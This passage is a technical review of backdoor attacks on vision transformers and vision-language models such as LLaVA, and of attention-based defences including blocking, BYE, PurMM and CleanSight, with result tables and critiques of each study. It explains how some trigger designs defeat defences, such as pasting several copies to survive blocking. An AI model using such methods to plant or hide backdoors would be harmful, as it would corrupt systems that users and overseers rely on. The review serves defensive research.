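Blocking therefore stopped about a fifth of the successful attacks, compared with nearly three quarters of the hidden-trigger attacks on ViT-Base. Gong and colleagues think the black square tends to land beside the trigger, within the area of raised attention. This is plausible, but they don't report how much the square and the trigger overlapped. They kept the area of raised attention below three times the size of the trigger, so a moderately larger square might cover both, but they don't report testing one.

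The effect of blocking on clean accuracy is also unclear. Overall clean accuracy is identical to two decimal places before and after blocking on all three datasets, although accuracy for the source class changes. Covering part of every image would normally change at least a few predictions, so the overall figures for after blocking may have been copied from the earlier ones instead of measured again.

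### A faint trigger on the object itself

*Attention-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wang, Wang and Jing, 2025) introduces AIBA, an attack that uses attention rollout to find the 24 most attended patches of each image and adds the same faint pattern to all of them. Because the model already attends to these patches, the pattern doesn't need to attract attention and only has to produce the target class. The trigger moves with the object, so a defender can't learn a fixed location from earlier images.

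AIBA succeeded on more than 99.9% of triggered images with four transformers on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With the largest DeiT on ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 81.80% to 81.54%.

Wang and colleagues introduced three measures of how much a trigger disturbs attention. Each compares the attention map of a triggered image with that of the same image without the trigger. The attention residual adds up the differences over all patches and averages the result over all images:

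attention residual = average of Σⱼ |Aⱼ(triggered) − Aⱼ(clean)|

where Aⱼ is the attention on patch j. If each map adds up to 1, half of this number is the share of attention that moved to a different place. The other two measures treat the maps as pictures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio is based on squared differences, and higher values mean that the maps are more alike. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look, and lower values mean that they are more alike. These are the results for the largest DeiT on ImageNet:

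| Attack | Attention residual | Peak signal-to-noise ratio | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBIA | 0.503 | 12.07 | 0.0081 |
| BadViT (faint version) | 0.417 | 11.63 | 0.0057 |
| TrojViT | 0.399 | 12.63 | 0.022 |
| BadNets | 0.091 | 19.32 | 0.0024 |
| AIBA | 0.078 | 20.68 | 0.000058 |
| WaNet | 0.011 | 16.26 | 0.035 |

If each map adds up to 1, DBIA moved about 25% of the attention and AIBA about 4%. The table confirms that the attacks designed to attract attention disturb it far more than the others do. WaNet's residual is seven times lower than AIBA's, so the table doesn't show that AIBA disturbs attention least. WaNet does worse than AIBA on the other two measures, possibly because its changes are concentrated in fewer patches, and squared differences give more weight to concentrated changes.

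Blocking can still work on a trigger with a low residual. BadNets has almost the same residual as AIBA, yet in Li's tests one kind of BadNets patch had a low success rate after blocking. A defender never sees the clean version of a triggered image, so the size of the change matters less than where the attention map peaks and how much of the trigger remains after blocking.

### Blocking against AIBA

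A single black square would cover only a few of AIBA's 24 patches, so Wang and colleagues gave the defender a stronger blocking method that masks the N most attended patches, wherever they are.

| Patches masked | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 81.54% |
| 1 | 99.93% | 81.50% |
| 2 | 99.89% | 81.45% |
| 4 | 99.80% | 81.35% |
| 8 | 99.26% | 81.02% |
| 16 | 85.18% | 77.53% |

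Masking four patches, which have about the same area as the 30×30 square in the original experiments, had almost no effect. Masking 16 patches reduced attack success by 14.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.0. Blocking had been far more effective against the hidden-trigger attack on ViT-Base and had reduced clean accuracy less.

AIBA's trigger is hard to mask because it occupies the same patches as the object. A defender can cover a trigger in the corner of a photograph with little effect on classification, but covering AIBA's trigger removes the parts of the picture that the model relies on to recognise the object. Masking only a few patches leaves enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor, while masking many makes clean images harder to classify. The defender also can't detect the trigger from where the attention map peaks, because the peak is on the object in ordinary photographs too.

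The attention map probably still leads the defender to the trigger. The attacker chooses the most attended patches, and the trigger hardly changes the map, so most of the 16 patches that the defender masks should contain a piece of it. Masking seems to fail because the remaining pieces are enough. Even if all 16 masked patches contained a piece of the trigger, eight pieces would be left. Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the attack with only four patches, which succeeded on 99.76% of images. That was a different model, but it shows that a backdoor can work with very few pieces.

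The test therefore stopped before masking enough patches to cover the whole trigger. Masking 24 patches might have lowered attack success much further, though clean accuracy was already falling quickly between 8 and 16. A smaller trigger would also be easier to cover. Masking four patches lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points in the table and might be enough against the four-patch version, but Wang and colleagues report no blocking results for that version. An attacker who expected blocking would presumably choose a larger trigger, and increasing it to 32 patches raised the attention residual only from 0.078 to 0.081.

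Wang and colleagues do not report two measurements that would help to interpret the result. Attack success after masking 16 random patches would show how much the attention map contributes to the drop. Accuracy on triggered images after masking would show whether the model recovers the correct class or makes a different mistake.

AIBA's attacker also trains the whole model, alternately adjusting the trigger and the weights to fit each other. The results therefore don't show that an attacker who only poisons the training data could hide a trigger on the object equally well. Megatron is better evidence for that case, since its attacker supplies only data and, on the three datasets above, still kept a success rate of at least 70% after blocking.

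### Patch dropping against AIBA

Random patch dropping was no more effective. In Wang and colleagues' test, which used 100 trials per image, it flagged 1.7% to 3.8% of AIBA's triggered images, depending on the drop rate, but 9% to 11% of clean ones. The trigger is spread across 24 patches, so random dropping rarely removes enough of it to change the label.

Patch shuffling could not flag any images, though it might seem better suited to AIBA. The test flags images with fewer label changes than a threshold calculated from clean images, and that threshold was zero.

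The threshold for patch dropping may also explain why the method failed against BadViT. At a drop rate of 10%, Wang and colleagues had to set the threshold at 20 label changes in 100 trials, because some clean photographs change label that often. A trigger in a single patch is dropped in only about 10 of 100 trials, so the image would stay below the threshold even if removing the trigger changed the label every time.

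## A 2026 re-test of blocking, with triggers in several places

AIBA spreads one faint trigger over 24 patches of the object. The attack in *PASTA* uses a trigger that fits inside a single patch, and the attacker can paste one or more copies of it anywhere in the image. *PASTA* also tested blocking on six older attacks, including DBIA, BadViT and TrojViT.

### Triggers that work at untrained positions

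The team fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet with the trigger always in the same patch. They then moved the trigger to each of the 196 patches in turn and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over all positions:

average success = (1/n) Σᵢ ASRᵢ

where i is the position of the trigger and n is the number of positions. A trigger that worked perfectly at its trained position and nowhere else would score 1/196, or about 0.5%. Triggers trained in the centre scored 79.76% when they were a faint pattern added to the patch, and 99.30% when they replaced the patch's pixels.

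Part of the explanation is that a transformer multiplies every patch by the same learned matrix to make tokens, so an added pattern shifts the token by the same vector wherever the patch is. Only the position vector differs. Position still matters somewhat. Triggers trained in the centre were less effective in the four corners, and a faint trigger trained in the top left corner worked well only in its own row and column. Stronger patterns worked in more places. Among four triggers trained in the centre, the average rose from 67.01% for the faintest to 98.89% for the strongest.

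In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average was about 10%, and moving the trigger by a few pixels broke the attack. The figures for ResNet-18 on ImageNet were 5.04% and 7.52% with two sizes of trigger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team moved triggers one pixel at a time in convolutional networks but 16 pixels at a time in transformers, where the trigger therefore always filled exactly one patch. But *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024) also found that altered versions of a trigger succeed more often in vision transformers than in convolutional networks.

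Some patch triggers rarely work on a vision transformer when moved from their trained position. On ImageNet, a 16×16 BadNets patch succeeded on 99.93% of images at its trained position but on only 1.17% when averaged over all positions. The average was 2.33% for DBIA and 99.83% for BadViT. The team attributes BadViT's high average to the strength of its pattern. The transformer architecture makes it possible for a trigger to work at other positions, but how well it does so depends on the trigger's design and training.

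If a trigger works anywhere in the image, an attacker can paste several copies, and any one left uncovered is usually enough to defeat blocking. Subramanya and colleagues blocked a 30×30 square, which touches at most nine patches, so at least one of ten copies always stays completely exposed. A better attention map would not help, because the defender would still cover only one region.

### How PASTA uses the effect

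PASTA's attacker trains the whole model and then publishes it. The training alternates between adjusting the trigger and the weights, so that each adapts to the other. It rewards the model for classifying clean images correctly and triggered ones as the target class, and penalises visible changes to the image and changes to the attention map. The trigger appears at several positions during training, including the corners, where the effect is otherwise weakest.

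With ViT-Base, the trigger succeeded on 97.70% of ImageNet images on average over all positions, and on at least 98.87% of images in each of three smaller datasets. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 73.38%, compared with 77.34% for a model without the backdoor. This is a loss of 3.96 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the largest loss as 2.96.

The attacker also can't make the trigger arbitrarily faint. With the two penalties at their highest weights, attack success on a small transformer fell to 10.80%.

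The team measured how visible the trigger is with a single copy in the top left corner. On ImageNet, that copy changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 2.3, compared with 39.3 for a BadNets patch. Ten copies in separate patches would change it √10 times as much, or about 7.3, which is far less than BadNets. The team gives no measurement of how ten copies affect the attention map.

### Blocking against seven attacks

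These are the ImageNet results, all with ViT-Base. The second column is the Euclidean distance between the attention maps of an image with and without the trigger.

| Attack | Change in attention map | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.7 | 99.93% | 3.01% | 70.23% | 66.62% |
| Hidden trigger | 2.5 | 81.33% | 72.16% | 68.85% | 57.80% |
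| WaNet | 1.3 | 96.65% | 88.75% | 78.04% | 68.49% |
| BadViT | 8.9 | 99.85% | 98.42% | 77.99% | 67.01% |
| TrojViT | 6.2 | 99.68% | 99.41% | 79.01% | 74.81% |
| DBIA | 12.0 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 74.33% | 72.34% |
| PASTA, one place | 0.4 | 99.56% | 96.52% | 73.38% | 62.20% |
| PASTA, ten places | – | – | 100.00% | 73.38% | 62.20% |

Blocking almost eliminated the BadNets attack but did little against the others. The result for ten copies of PASTA's trigger is the easiest to accept, because it follows from how the copies are laid out in the image and hardly depends on how the team implemented the defence.

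The picture is more mixed on the smaller datasets. These are the attack success rates after blocking:

| Attack | Ten ImageNet classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.80% | 33.62% | 1.58% |
| Hidden trigger | 50.00% | 56.00% | 81.60% |
| WaNet | 78.40% | 14.50% | 1.56% |
| BadViT | 52.00% | 99.31% | 99.06% |
| TrojViT | 94.80% | 99.58% | 98.24% |
| DBIA | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
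| PASTA, one fixed place | 57.40% | 61.48% | 55.59% |
| PASTA, one random place | 47.40% | 40.20% | 40.88% |
| PASTA, ten fixed places | 100.00% | 100.00% | 99.99% |

The low rates for WaNet on the two CIFAR datasets are unexpected because its trigger covers the whole image. The warps on these datasets were much fainter than those on ImageNet, so they may have been easier to disrupt.

Blocking cut the success of a single copy of PASTA's trigger by about two fifths on the smaller datasets. The team says that blocking struggles to find the trigger because the trigger hardly changes the attention map. But a 30×30 square placed at random would touch any given interior patch only about 5% of the time, and a corner patch even less often. So either the map located the trigger fairly often, or the square disrupted the model in some other way.

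The second explanation is plausible because the square also lowered the PASTA model's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 97.59% to 73.93%. Accuracy on triggered images would help decide between the two explanations, but the team doesn't report it.

### Why triggers that attract attention survive

DBIA, BadViT and TrojViT still succeeded more than 98% of the time on ImageNet after blocking, even though they changed the attention map most and so should have been the easiest to find.

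Trigger size probably explains the DBIA result, since a 30×30 square can hide at most 39% of its 48×48-pixel trigger. TrojViT can spread its trigger over several patches, although Zheng and colleagues also list a trigger size of 0.51% of the image, which is one patch. The TrojViT trigger in this test was probably larger, because the triggered ImageNet images had a structural similarity of only 0.922 to the originals. BadViT's images scored 0.992, about ten times closer to a perfect score of 1.

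Neither explanation works for BadViT, whose trigger fits inside one patch. If a black square covers that patch completely, the second classification can't depend on the trigger. The model should classify the image as it would a clean one with a black square on it, and it classified 67.01% of those correctly. The attack succeeded 98.42% of the time, so at least part of the trigger must have stayed visible in nearly every image.

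The square may have missed the trigger or left a strip of it exposed. Yuan and colleagues found that BadViT reached 99.87% with a 4×4-pixel trigger. This makes it plausible that a fragment of the full trigger would work, but doesn't prove it, because they trained a separate model for the smaller trigger. The trigger's usual position in the corner could also cause an error at the edge of the image. For example, a 16×16 square centred on the outermost pixel would cover only about a quarter of the patch.

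The differences between datasets fit the idea that a fragment of the trigger remained after blocking. Blocking weakened BadViT substantially only on the ten-class subset, where its pattern was faintest and changed the attention map least. A fragment of a faint pattern is less likely to activate the backdoor than a fragment of a strong one. If success depended mainly on finding the brightest spot, blocking should have done worst on that subset. Measuring the overlap between the square and the trigger would settle the question. Subramanya and colleagues reported this overlap for their own tests, but the PASTA team did not.

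### Whether the test matches the original defence

The results for the hidden-trigger attack are directly comparable, because Subramanya and colleagues tested blocking against it on the same architecture and dataset. Blocking stopped 73% of the successful attacks in their experiment but only 11% in the PASTA team's test.

Some of this gap may come from training. Subramanya and colleagues froze the backbone, while the PASTA team fine-tuned pretrained models. The PASTA team's hidden-trigger model had a clean accuracy of 68.85%, about ten points lower than the original one. If they trained the backbone too, the model may have learned to process the trigger in a way that no longer shows up in the map. That would be a serious limitation of blocking, since many users fine-tune whole models.

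The defence may also have been different. *PASTA* describes it as a black patch placed where attention is strongest, but doesn't specify the attention map or the patch size. Its attention pictures use plain attention rollout averaged over heads. The original defence used gradient rollout for the predicted class, which is better at separating the trigger from the object. If the re-test also used plain rollout for blocking, that could explain why the hidden trigger survived. This explains the BadViT result less well, because the pictures show attention shifting clearly towards the triggers of the older transformer attacks.

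The size of the square is hard to infer from the results. A 16×16 square would explain why blocking stopped a BadNets patch of the same size but not the larger triggers. However, a square that small should hardly affect clean images, since masking one patch barely changed clean accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests of AIBA. In the re-test, the loss of clean accuracy ranged from 2.0 points for the DBIA model to 11.2 for the PASTA model on ImageNet, and from 0.2 to 23.7 for the same two attacks on CIFAR-10. If the team had matched the square to each trigger, as Subramanya and colleagues did, the DBIA model should have lost the most accuracy.

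Some kinds of backdoor training may make a model depend on a few small regions, so that covering one does more damage. The settings may also have varied between attacks. The high success rates for single-patch triggers are only weak evidence against the original defence until someone repeats the comparison with gradient rollout, a stated square size and a randomly placed square as a control.

### Dropping and shuffling patches

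The team also applied random patch dropping and shuffling to images from the ten-class subset, repeating each operation 100 times. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Dropping | Shuffling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.2% | 55.8% | 40.0% |
| BadViT | 54.2% | 66.0% | 42.0% |
| TrojViT | 74.0% | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| DBIA | 96.4% | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| WaNet | 92.2% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
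| PASTA, one fixed place | 38.2% | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| PASTA, ten fixed places | 92.6% | 92.2% | 88.2% |

A single copy of PASTA's trigger was more fragile than any other patch trigger in the table, probably because it is so faint. Using ten copies offset this fragility. Random dropping has to remove or disable every copy to stop the attack, and shuffling only moves the copies to other positions where they also work. Using either operation as a repair also reduces accuracy on clean images. The PASTA model's clean accuracy fell from 96% to about 81% with dropping and 71% with shuffling.

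Khoa Doan and colleagues designed dropping and shuffling to detect triggers by counting label changes, but this didn't work well in the re-test either. Averaged over all attacks and datasets, the method flagged 10.34% of triggered images and 9.79% of clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them. It did better against one fixed copy of PASTA's trigger on CIFAR-10, flagging 73.4% of triggered images and 11.0% of clean ones. With ten copies, it flagged only 4.0% of triggered images.

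These figures are also hard to reconcile with the original study, where the method detected most BadNets images. The PASTA team flagged only 3.4% of them on CIFAR-10. The drop rate may be one reason. Yuan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also got poor results with this method. All three groups tested it to promote an attack, so they had little reason to search for its best settings.

Inspecting the model itself worked better against some of the older attacks. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. On a small transformer, BadViT, which blocking had mostly failed to stop, scored 6.13, well above the threshold of 2 for a suspicious model. PASTA scored below the threshold. The team suggests that a trigger that works anywhere in the image makes Neural Cleanse reconstruct larger patterns, which stand out less.

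### Blurring the image

The team proposes a Gaussian filter as a countermeasure. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, which smooths away fine patterns but leaves larger shapes recognisable. The defender doesn't need to locate the trigger, because the filter blurs the whole image.

These are the attack success rates after blurring with windows of 3×3 and 5×5 pixels. Before blurring, every rate was at least 99.6%.

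| Trigger positions | Ten ImageNet classes, 3×3 | Ten ImageNet classes, 5×5 | CIFAR-10, 3×3 | CIFAR-10, 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 62.30% | 1.17% | 91.21% | 27.53% |
| Ten, fixed | 100.00% | 4.49% | 100.00% | 82.22% |
| One, random | 34.38% | 0.78% | 78.32% | 18.16% |
| Ten, random | 99.21% | 3.32% | 99.80% | 61.32% |
| Twenty, random | 99.21% | 5.66% | 100.00% | 67.57% |

The larger window nearly stopped the attack on the ImageNet subset, even with twenty copies of the trigger, and changed clean accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it was much less effective against several copies. The team argues that more copies raise the chance that one lands in a detailed part of the image, where the pattern better survives smoothing. That may explain why ten copies work better than one, but not why the results differ between the datasets.

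The rates are consistent with samples of 512 images, which would make 1.17% six images. Clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset was 80% to 86% before blurring, compared with 96% in the main experiments, so the team may have used a smaller model here.

A defender could easily add blurring to blocking. Blurring would smooth away faint, fine patterns that are hard to locate, and blocking would cover solid coloured squares, which would probably survive a 5×5 blur but are easier to find on an attention map. The team did not test the combination, try blurring against the other six attacks, or train a trigger to withstand blurring. PASTA's attacker controls the training and could blur the triggered images there too, so the blurring results apply only to an attacker who doesn't expect the filter.

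## Masking trigger tokens in vision-language models (2025–2026)

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. Most have three parts. A vision transformer turns the image into one vector per patch. A small network, called the adapter, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model receives a single sequence of system tokens (fixed instructions), image tokens from the adapter and prompt tokens (the user's question). It writes the answer one token at a time, and at each step the newest token attends to all the tokens before it.

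LLaVA-1.5, the model researchers attack most often in this work, divides a picture into a 24×24 grid of patches and passes all 576 to the language model as image tokens. The language model's attention weights on these tokens therefore form a 24×24 map of the picture, showing which tokens it draws on for its answer. The maps in earlier sections came from attention inside the vision transformer.

Attackers in these experiments usually freeze the vision transformer and train only the adapter or LoRA, a set of small matrices added to the language model. Attention among the patches therefore stays the same as in a clean model, but the attacker can still change how much weight the language model gives to the trigger's tokens. Because the vision transformer has already mixed information between patches, removing the tokens at the trigger's position may not remove everything the trigger contributed.

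### Cleaning the fine-tuning data

Some companies fine-tune their models on data that customers upload. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, designed a filter called BYE for a provider who has no clean data to compare with. They noticed that a poisoned model's attention concentrates on the trigger, and they measured this concentration with entropy:

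H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

where aⱼ is the share of the image attention that goes to token j. If four tokens each get 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. If one token gets 0.97 and the other three get 0.01 each, it is only 0.17. For LLaVA's 576 tokens, the maximum is 6.36.

BYE has five steps.

1. Fine-tune the model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. Run the model on every training example. In each layer, average the heads' attention from the first answer token to the image tokens and compute the entropy.
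3. Fit two bell curves to each layer's entropies. Keep the layer if |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) is at least 2, where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the curves.
4. Average each example's entropy over the remaining layers, fit two bell curves again, and discard every example in the lower group.
5. Fine-tune the model on the rest.

Suppose the two curves in a layer have means of 5 and 3. If both standard deviations are 0.6, the index in step 3 is 2.4 and the layer stays, but if both are 1, the index falls to 1.4 and the layer drops out. Rong and colleagues found that fitting curves to each dataset works much better than a fixed cutoff. They measured this with the F1 score, which is high only if a filter finds most of the poisoned examples and removes few clean ones. With LLaVA, a cutoff of 4.5 scored 29% to 72% on four datasets, while the fitted curves scored 87% to 99.6%.

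In these experiments, a tenth of the training images had a small black square in the centre and the answer "Backdoor Attack!". These are the attack success rates before and after cleaning:

| Dataset | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | InternVL before | InternVL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 97.32% | 0.05% | 97.12% | 8.97% |
| IconQA (diagrams) | 87.85% | 0.00% | 92.13% | 6.87% |
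| Flickr30k (captions) | 82.80% | 1.40% | 76.60% | 12.40% |
| RSVQA (satellite images) | 99.90% | 0.00% | 99.76% | 7.18% |

Performance on clean images changed by less than three points in every case.

The attack did not always succeed more often when BYE missed more poisoned examples. With LLaVA on Flickr30k, BYE missed about 200 of 1,000, but the attack almost never succeeded. The trigger may have attracted little attention in those images, in which case the model probably learned little from them. With InternVL on RSVQA, BYE missed about two of 1,000, yet the attack still succeeded 7% of the time, which the paper doesn't explain.

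In *TCAP*, another team (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) tested BYE on ScienceQA with three models and got much worse results with two of them. Against a BadNets patch, BYE's F1 score was 97.9% with InternVL2.5, as in the original study, but 25.1% with Qwen3-VL and 6.7% with LLaVA-NeXT. With Qwen3-VL, it found nearly all the poisoned examples but discarded about two thirds of the dataset to do so. Newer models may not concentrate their attention on a patch as strongly.

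Whole-image triggers defeat BYE because a model that responds to a blended overlay can gather evidence from every token. Its attention need not become concentrated, and the entropy sometimes rises. When it does, the low-entropy group that BYE discards consists of clean examples. This apparently happened with LLaVA-NeXT on ScienceQA, where 10% of the examples were poisoned. The reported detection rates imply that BYE discarded about 91% of the data and that more than 90% of what it kept was poisoned. The retrained model gave the attacker's answer on every triggered image and answered no clean question correctly.

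Liu and colleagues propose measuring how each head divides its attention among the system tokens, the image and the question. In a poisoned model, a few heads in the deeper layers shift attention from the instructions to the image when a trigger is present, and a few others do the opposite. Their filter finds the heads whose attention to the instructions separates the examples most clearly, then classifies each example by a vote across those heads. Its F1 scores were between 82% and 100% for five kinds of trigger, four of which cover the whole image.

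### PurMM

*PurMM* (AAAI 2026) removes suspicious image tokens while the model is in use, for providers who may not want to retrain a deployed model. Jiang, Liang and colleagues found that attention on triggered and clean images looks similar in the early layers of the language model, and that attention hijacking appears mainly in the deeper ones. PurMM uses this difference to decide which tokens to remove.

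1. In each layer, average the attention over all heads. For each image token, compute the average weight it receives from itself and the tokens after it.
2. Sort the image tokens into groups with similar averages and mark the group with the highest average. Combine the marked tokens from all layers.
3. Keep a mark only if the token was marked in the second half of the layers or is next to a token that was.
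4. Set the vectors of the marked tokens to zero and generate the answer again.

If an early layer marks a token in a corner and the deeper layers mark only four tokens in the centre, step 3 clears the corner token. This step matters because every layer has a most attended group, even on a clean image. PurMM does not check whether an image contains a trigger, so it removes part of every image, as blocking does in image classifiers.

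The trigger was again a black square in the centre of a tenth of the training images, and the attackers used LoRA. Clean performance means accuracy for the two question sets and CIDEr, a score for similarity to captions written by people, for captions.

| Model and dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean performance before | Clean performance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 99.55% | 0.84% | 87.26 | 84.63 |
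| LLaVA, IconQA | 84.40% | 4.04% | 82.30 | 80.07 |
| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 83.00% | 5.40% | 71.23 | 66.22 |
| InternVL, ScienceQA | 97.47% | 8.53% | 97.92 | 90.33 |
| InternVL, IconQA | 93.07% | 31.52% | 97.21 | 93.94 |
| InternVL, Flickr30k | 85.50% | 27.30% | 47.84 | 46.19 |

PurMM also raised LLaVA's accuracy on triggered ScienceQA images from 0.35% to 83.94%, almost the same as on clean images. Without step 3, accuracy reached only 75.81%. The results for InternVL were clearly weaker, perhaps because many models other than LLaVA merge or compress patches before passing them to the language model, which makes the trigger harder to isolate.

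As a control, Jiang and colleagues removed a random 20% of LLaVA's image tokens, and the attack on ScienceQA still succeeded 99.21% of the time. This result is weak evidence about whether attention found the right tokens, because the trigger touches four tokens on a square image, and a random 20% would include all four in only about one image in 600.

The paper reports results only for localised triggers, not for blended overlays or warps. It argues that attackers prefer local triggers because they are easy to insert and work in the physical world. A logo that fitted in with the picture was somewhat harder to remove than a black square, and the logo attack still succeeded 5.80% of the time after purification.

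### CleanSight

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CleanSight, a defence that decides whether an image is suspicious before removing anything. In the middle layers of a vision-language model, image tokens normally get much less attention than text tokens. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse on triggered images, with attention shifting from the question to the image, and CleanSight looks for this shift.

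1. In layers 10, 11 and 12 of LLaVA's language model, take each head's total attention from the newest token to the image tokens and divide it by the total attention to the prompt tokens.
2. Compute the same ratios for 200 clean examples and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each.
3. Score the new input by its distance from the clean examples, d = √Σ((s − μ)/σ)², where s is a ratio and the sum covers all heads in the three layers.
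4. Flag the input if d is above the 99th percentile of the clean scores.
5. If the input is flagged, find every image token that gets a weight above 0.0001 from any head in layer 12. Reduce its weight to almost zero in all later layers and for the rest of the answer.

LLaVA's language model has 32 heads per layer, so three layers give 96 ratios. If each ratio is one standard deviation from its mean, the score is √96, or 9.8. If one is 20 standard deviations away instead, the score rises to 22.2. An average over the heads could hide that unusual head. The choice of layers is based on earlier experiments by other researchers, who cut the attention between image and text one layer at a time and found that the image begins to influence the text tokens around layer 10.

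In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA's adapter on 3,000 examples, half of them poisoned. Besides BadNets, WaNet and a blended overlay, they used ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image. They also used two attacks designed for vision-language models, TrojVLM and VLOOD. Both use a patch trigger and insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer. Before the defence, every attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time on VQAv2 and OKVQA, two sets of questions about photographs. The clean columns give answer scores out of 100.

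| Attack | VQAv2: attack success after | VQAv2: clean before | VQAv2: clean after | OKVQA: attack success after | OKVQA: clean before | OKVQA: clean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0% | 62.89 | 62.63 | 0% | 61.07 | 56.90 |
| Blended | 0% | 67.06 | 68.36 | 2.73% | 57.55 | 57.81 |
| ISSBA | 0% | 65.49 | 63.02 | 0% | 57.55 | 57.94 |
| WaNet | 0% | 68.10 | 68.10 | 0% | 61.98 | 55.86 |
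| TrojVLM | 3.14% | 68.36 | 65.46 | 4.74% | 52.67 | 48.66 |
| VLOOD | 0% | 53.65 | 64.97 | 0% | 66.54 | 53.26 |

Two sets of captions gave similar success rates. CleanSight also reduced the success rates of BadNets, the blended overlay and ISSBA to about 5% or less on several other models, including four sizes of Qwen3-VL, where every rate was zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe clean performance as almost unchanged, which is true for most rows, but the VLOOD model's score rose by 11 points on VQAv2 and fell by 13 on OKVQA. Most of the reported rates are multiples of 1/256, so each test probably used 256 images. Chance may explain the smaller differences, but a 13-point loss is harder to explain that way. When Zhang and colleagues removed the detection step on VQAv2 and pruned every image, clean scores fell by 10 to 13 points, so CleanSight may have flagged most of the clean OKVQA images.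 They give false-alarm rates only for other attacks, usually below 5%.

They also compared CleanSight with BDMAE, Sun and colleagues' method for redrawing suspicious patches. On VQAv2, every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time against BDMAE. The comparison is not quite fair to BDMAE, because the version they used kept the image score but dropped the label score, which Sun and colleagues had found more useful against small triggers.

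Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on CleanSight, compare it directly with PurMM in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. Both defences stopped BadNets completely. TrojVLM still succeeded 50.0% of the time against PurMM and 11.7% against CleanSight. The CleanSight figure is more than twice the highest rate for TrojVLM in the original CleanSight tests. TrojVLM leaves most of the answer intact, so it may need to shift less attention. The paper's own method edits the model's weights once, before use. Its total computation falls below PurMM's after 16 questions and below CleanSight's after 68, which suggests that PurMM adds about four times as much computation per question as CleanSight.

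### Whether the attention causes the wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues argue that attention plays a part in the attack, because the backdoor stops working when they suppress the tokens with attention spikes. This intervention is stronger evidence than a heatmap that peaks on the trigger, since attention to the trigger could be a side effect of the attack without contributing to it.

As a control, the researchers removed a random 90% of the image tokens from flagged inputs, and the three attacks they tested still succeeded at least 98.8% of the time. Stopping the backdoor therefore depends on which tokens are removed. Suppressing the attended tokens also restored sensible answers to questions about triggered images, so the model was still working.

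In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept all the tokens and gradually evened out the attention from the answer to the image tokens. The attack disappeared once the attention was completely uniform, although the trigger was still in the picture. This test changes only the attention, whereas removing a token also removes its content. But completely uniform attention could also prevent the model from using anything specific in the image, and the paper gives no clean scores for this test.

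It is much less certain that CleanSight removes only the trigger. It removes a token if a single head gives that token more than 0.0001 of its attention. A head that divided all its attention evenly among 576 image tokens would give each 0.0017, 17 times the cutoff. A head that gave the image only a tenth of its attention would still exceed the cutoff on an average token. CleanSight may therefore suppress most of the image after layer 12, but the paper doesn't report how many tokens it removes. A cutoff of 0.001 also brought attack success close to zero. That cutoff is somewhat more selective but still below the even share of 0.0017.

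The random control also suggests that tokens outside the trigger matter. The BadNets trigger was a 30-pixel square in the top left corner, which would touch nine tokens on LLaVA's 336-pixel input. Removing a random 90% of the image tokens would remove all nine in about 39% of images. If the backdoor depended only on those nine, the attack should have failed on these images, but it succeeded on every image in the test. Unless the same random tokens were removed each time, other image tokens must have carried enough of the trigger's influence for the attack to work. They could have picked it up in the vision transformer or in the early layers of the language model, where each image token can attend to those before it.

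The experiments are good evidence that the attack depends on the later layers using a set of highly attended image tokens. They don't show that these tokens are the trigger region, or that the attention spike alone would be enough to produce the wrong answer. Removing exactly the trigger's tokens, and separately the same number of other highly attended tokens, would help settle whether the set is the trigger region. Raising the attention on a few tokens of a clean image would test whether the spike is enough.

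### Why whole-image triggers can be removed

CleanSight reduced WaNet's success rate to between 0% and 0.39% on all four datasets, and the blended overlay's to at most 2.73%. In an image classifier, covering a single square of the image had weakened WaNet only slightly.

Part of the explanation is that CleanSight measures the total attention on the image, which can rise even when the attention is spread out, while BYE's entropy depends on how concentrated the attention is. CleanSight can also remove tokens anywhere in the image. The blended overlay needed a lower cutoff than the other triggers, which is consistent with its influence being spread over more tokens.

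The timing of the removal probably matters too. A black square on the input hides part of the object from every layer of the model. CleanSight waits until after layer 12, when the text tokens have absorbed some of the image's content, so the model can lose many image tokens and still answer. Zhang and colleagues also estimated which word the model favoured at each layer. On clean images, the correct answer gained strength from layer 11 onwards, while on triggered images the attacker's word overtook it only between layers 24 and 32. Pruning after layer 12 therefore preserves much of the image's content and is still early enough to stop the attack.

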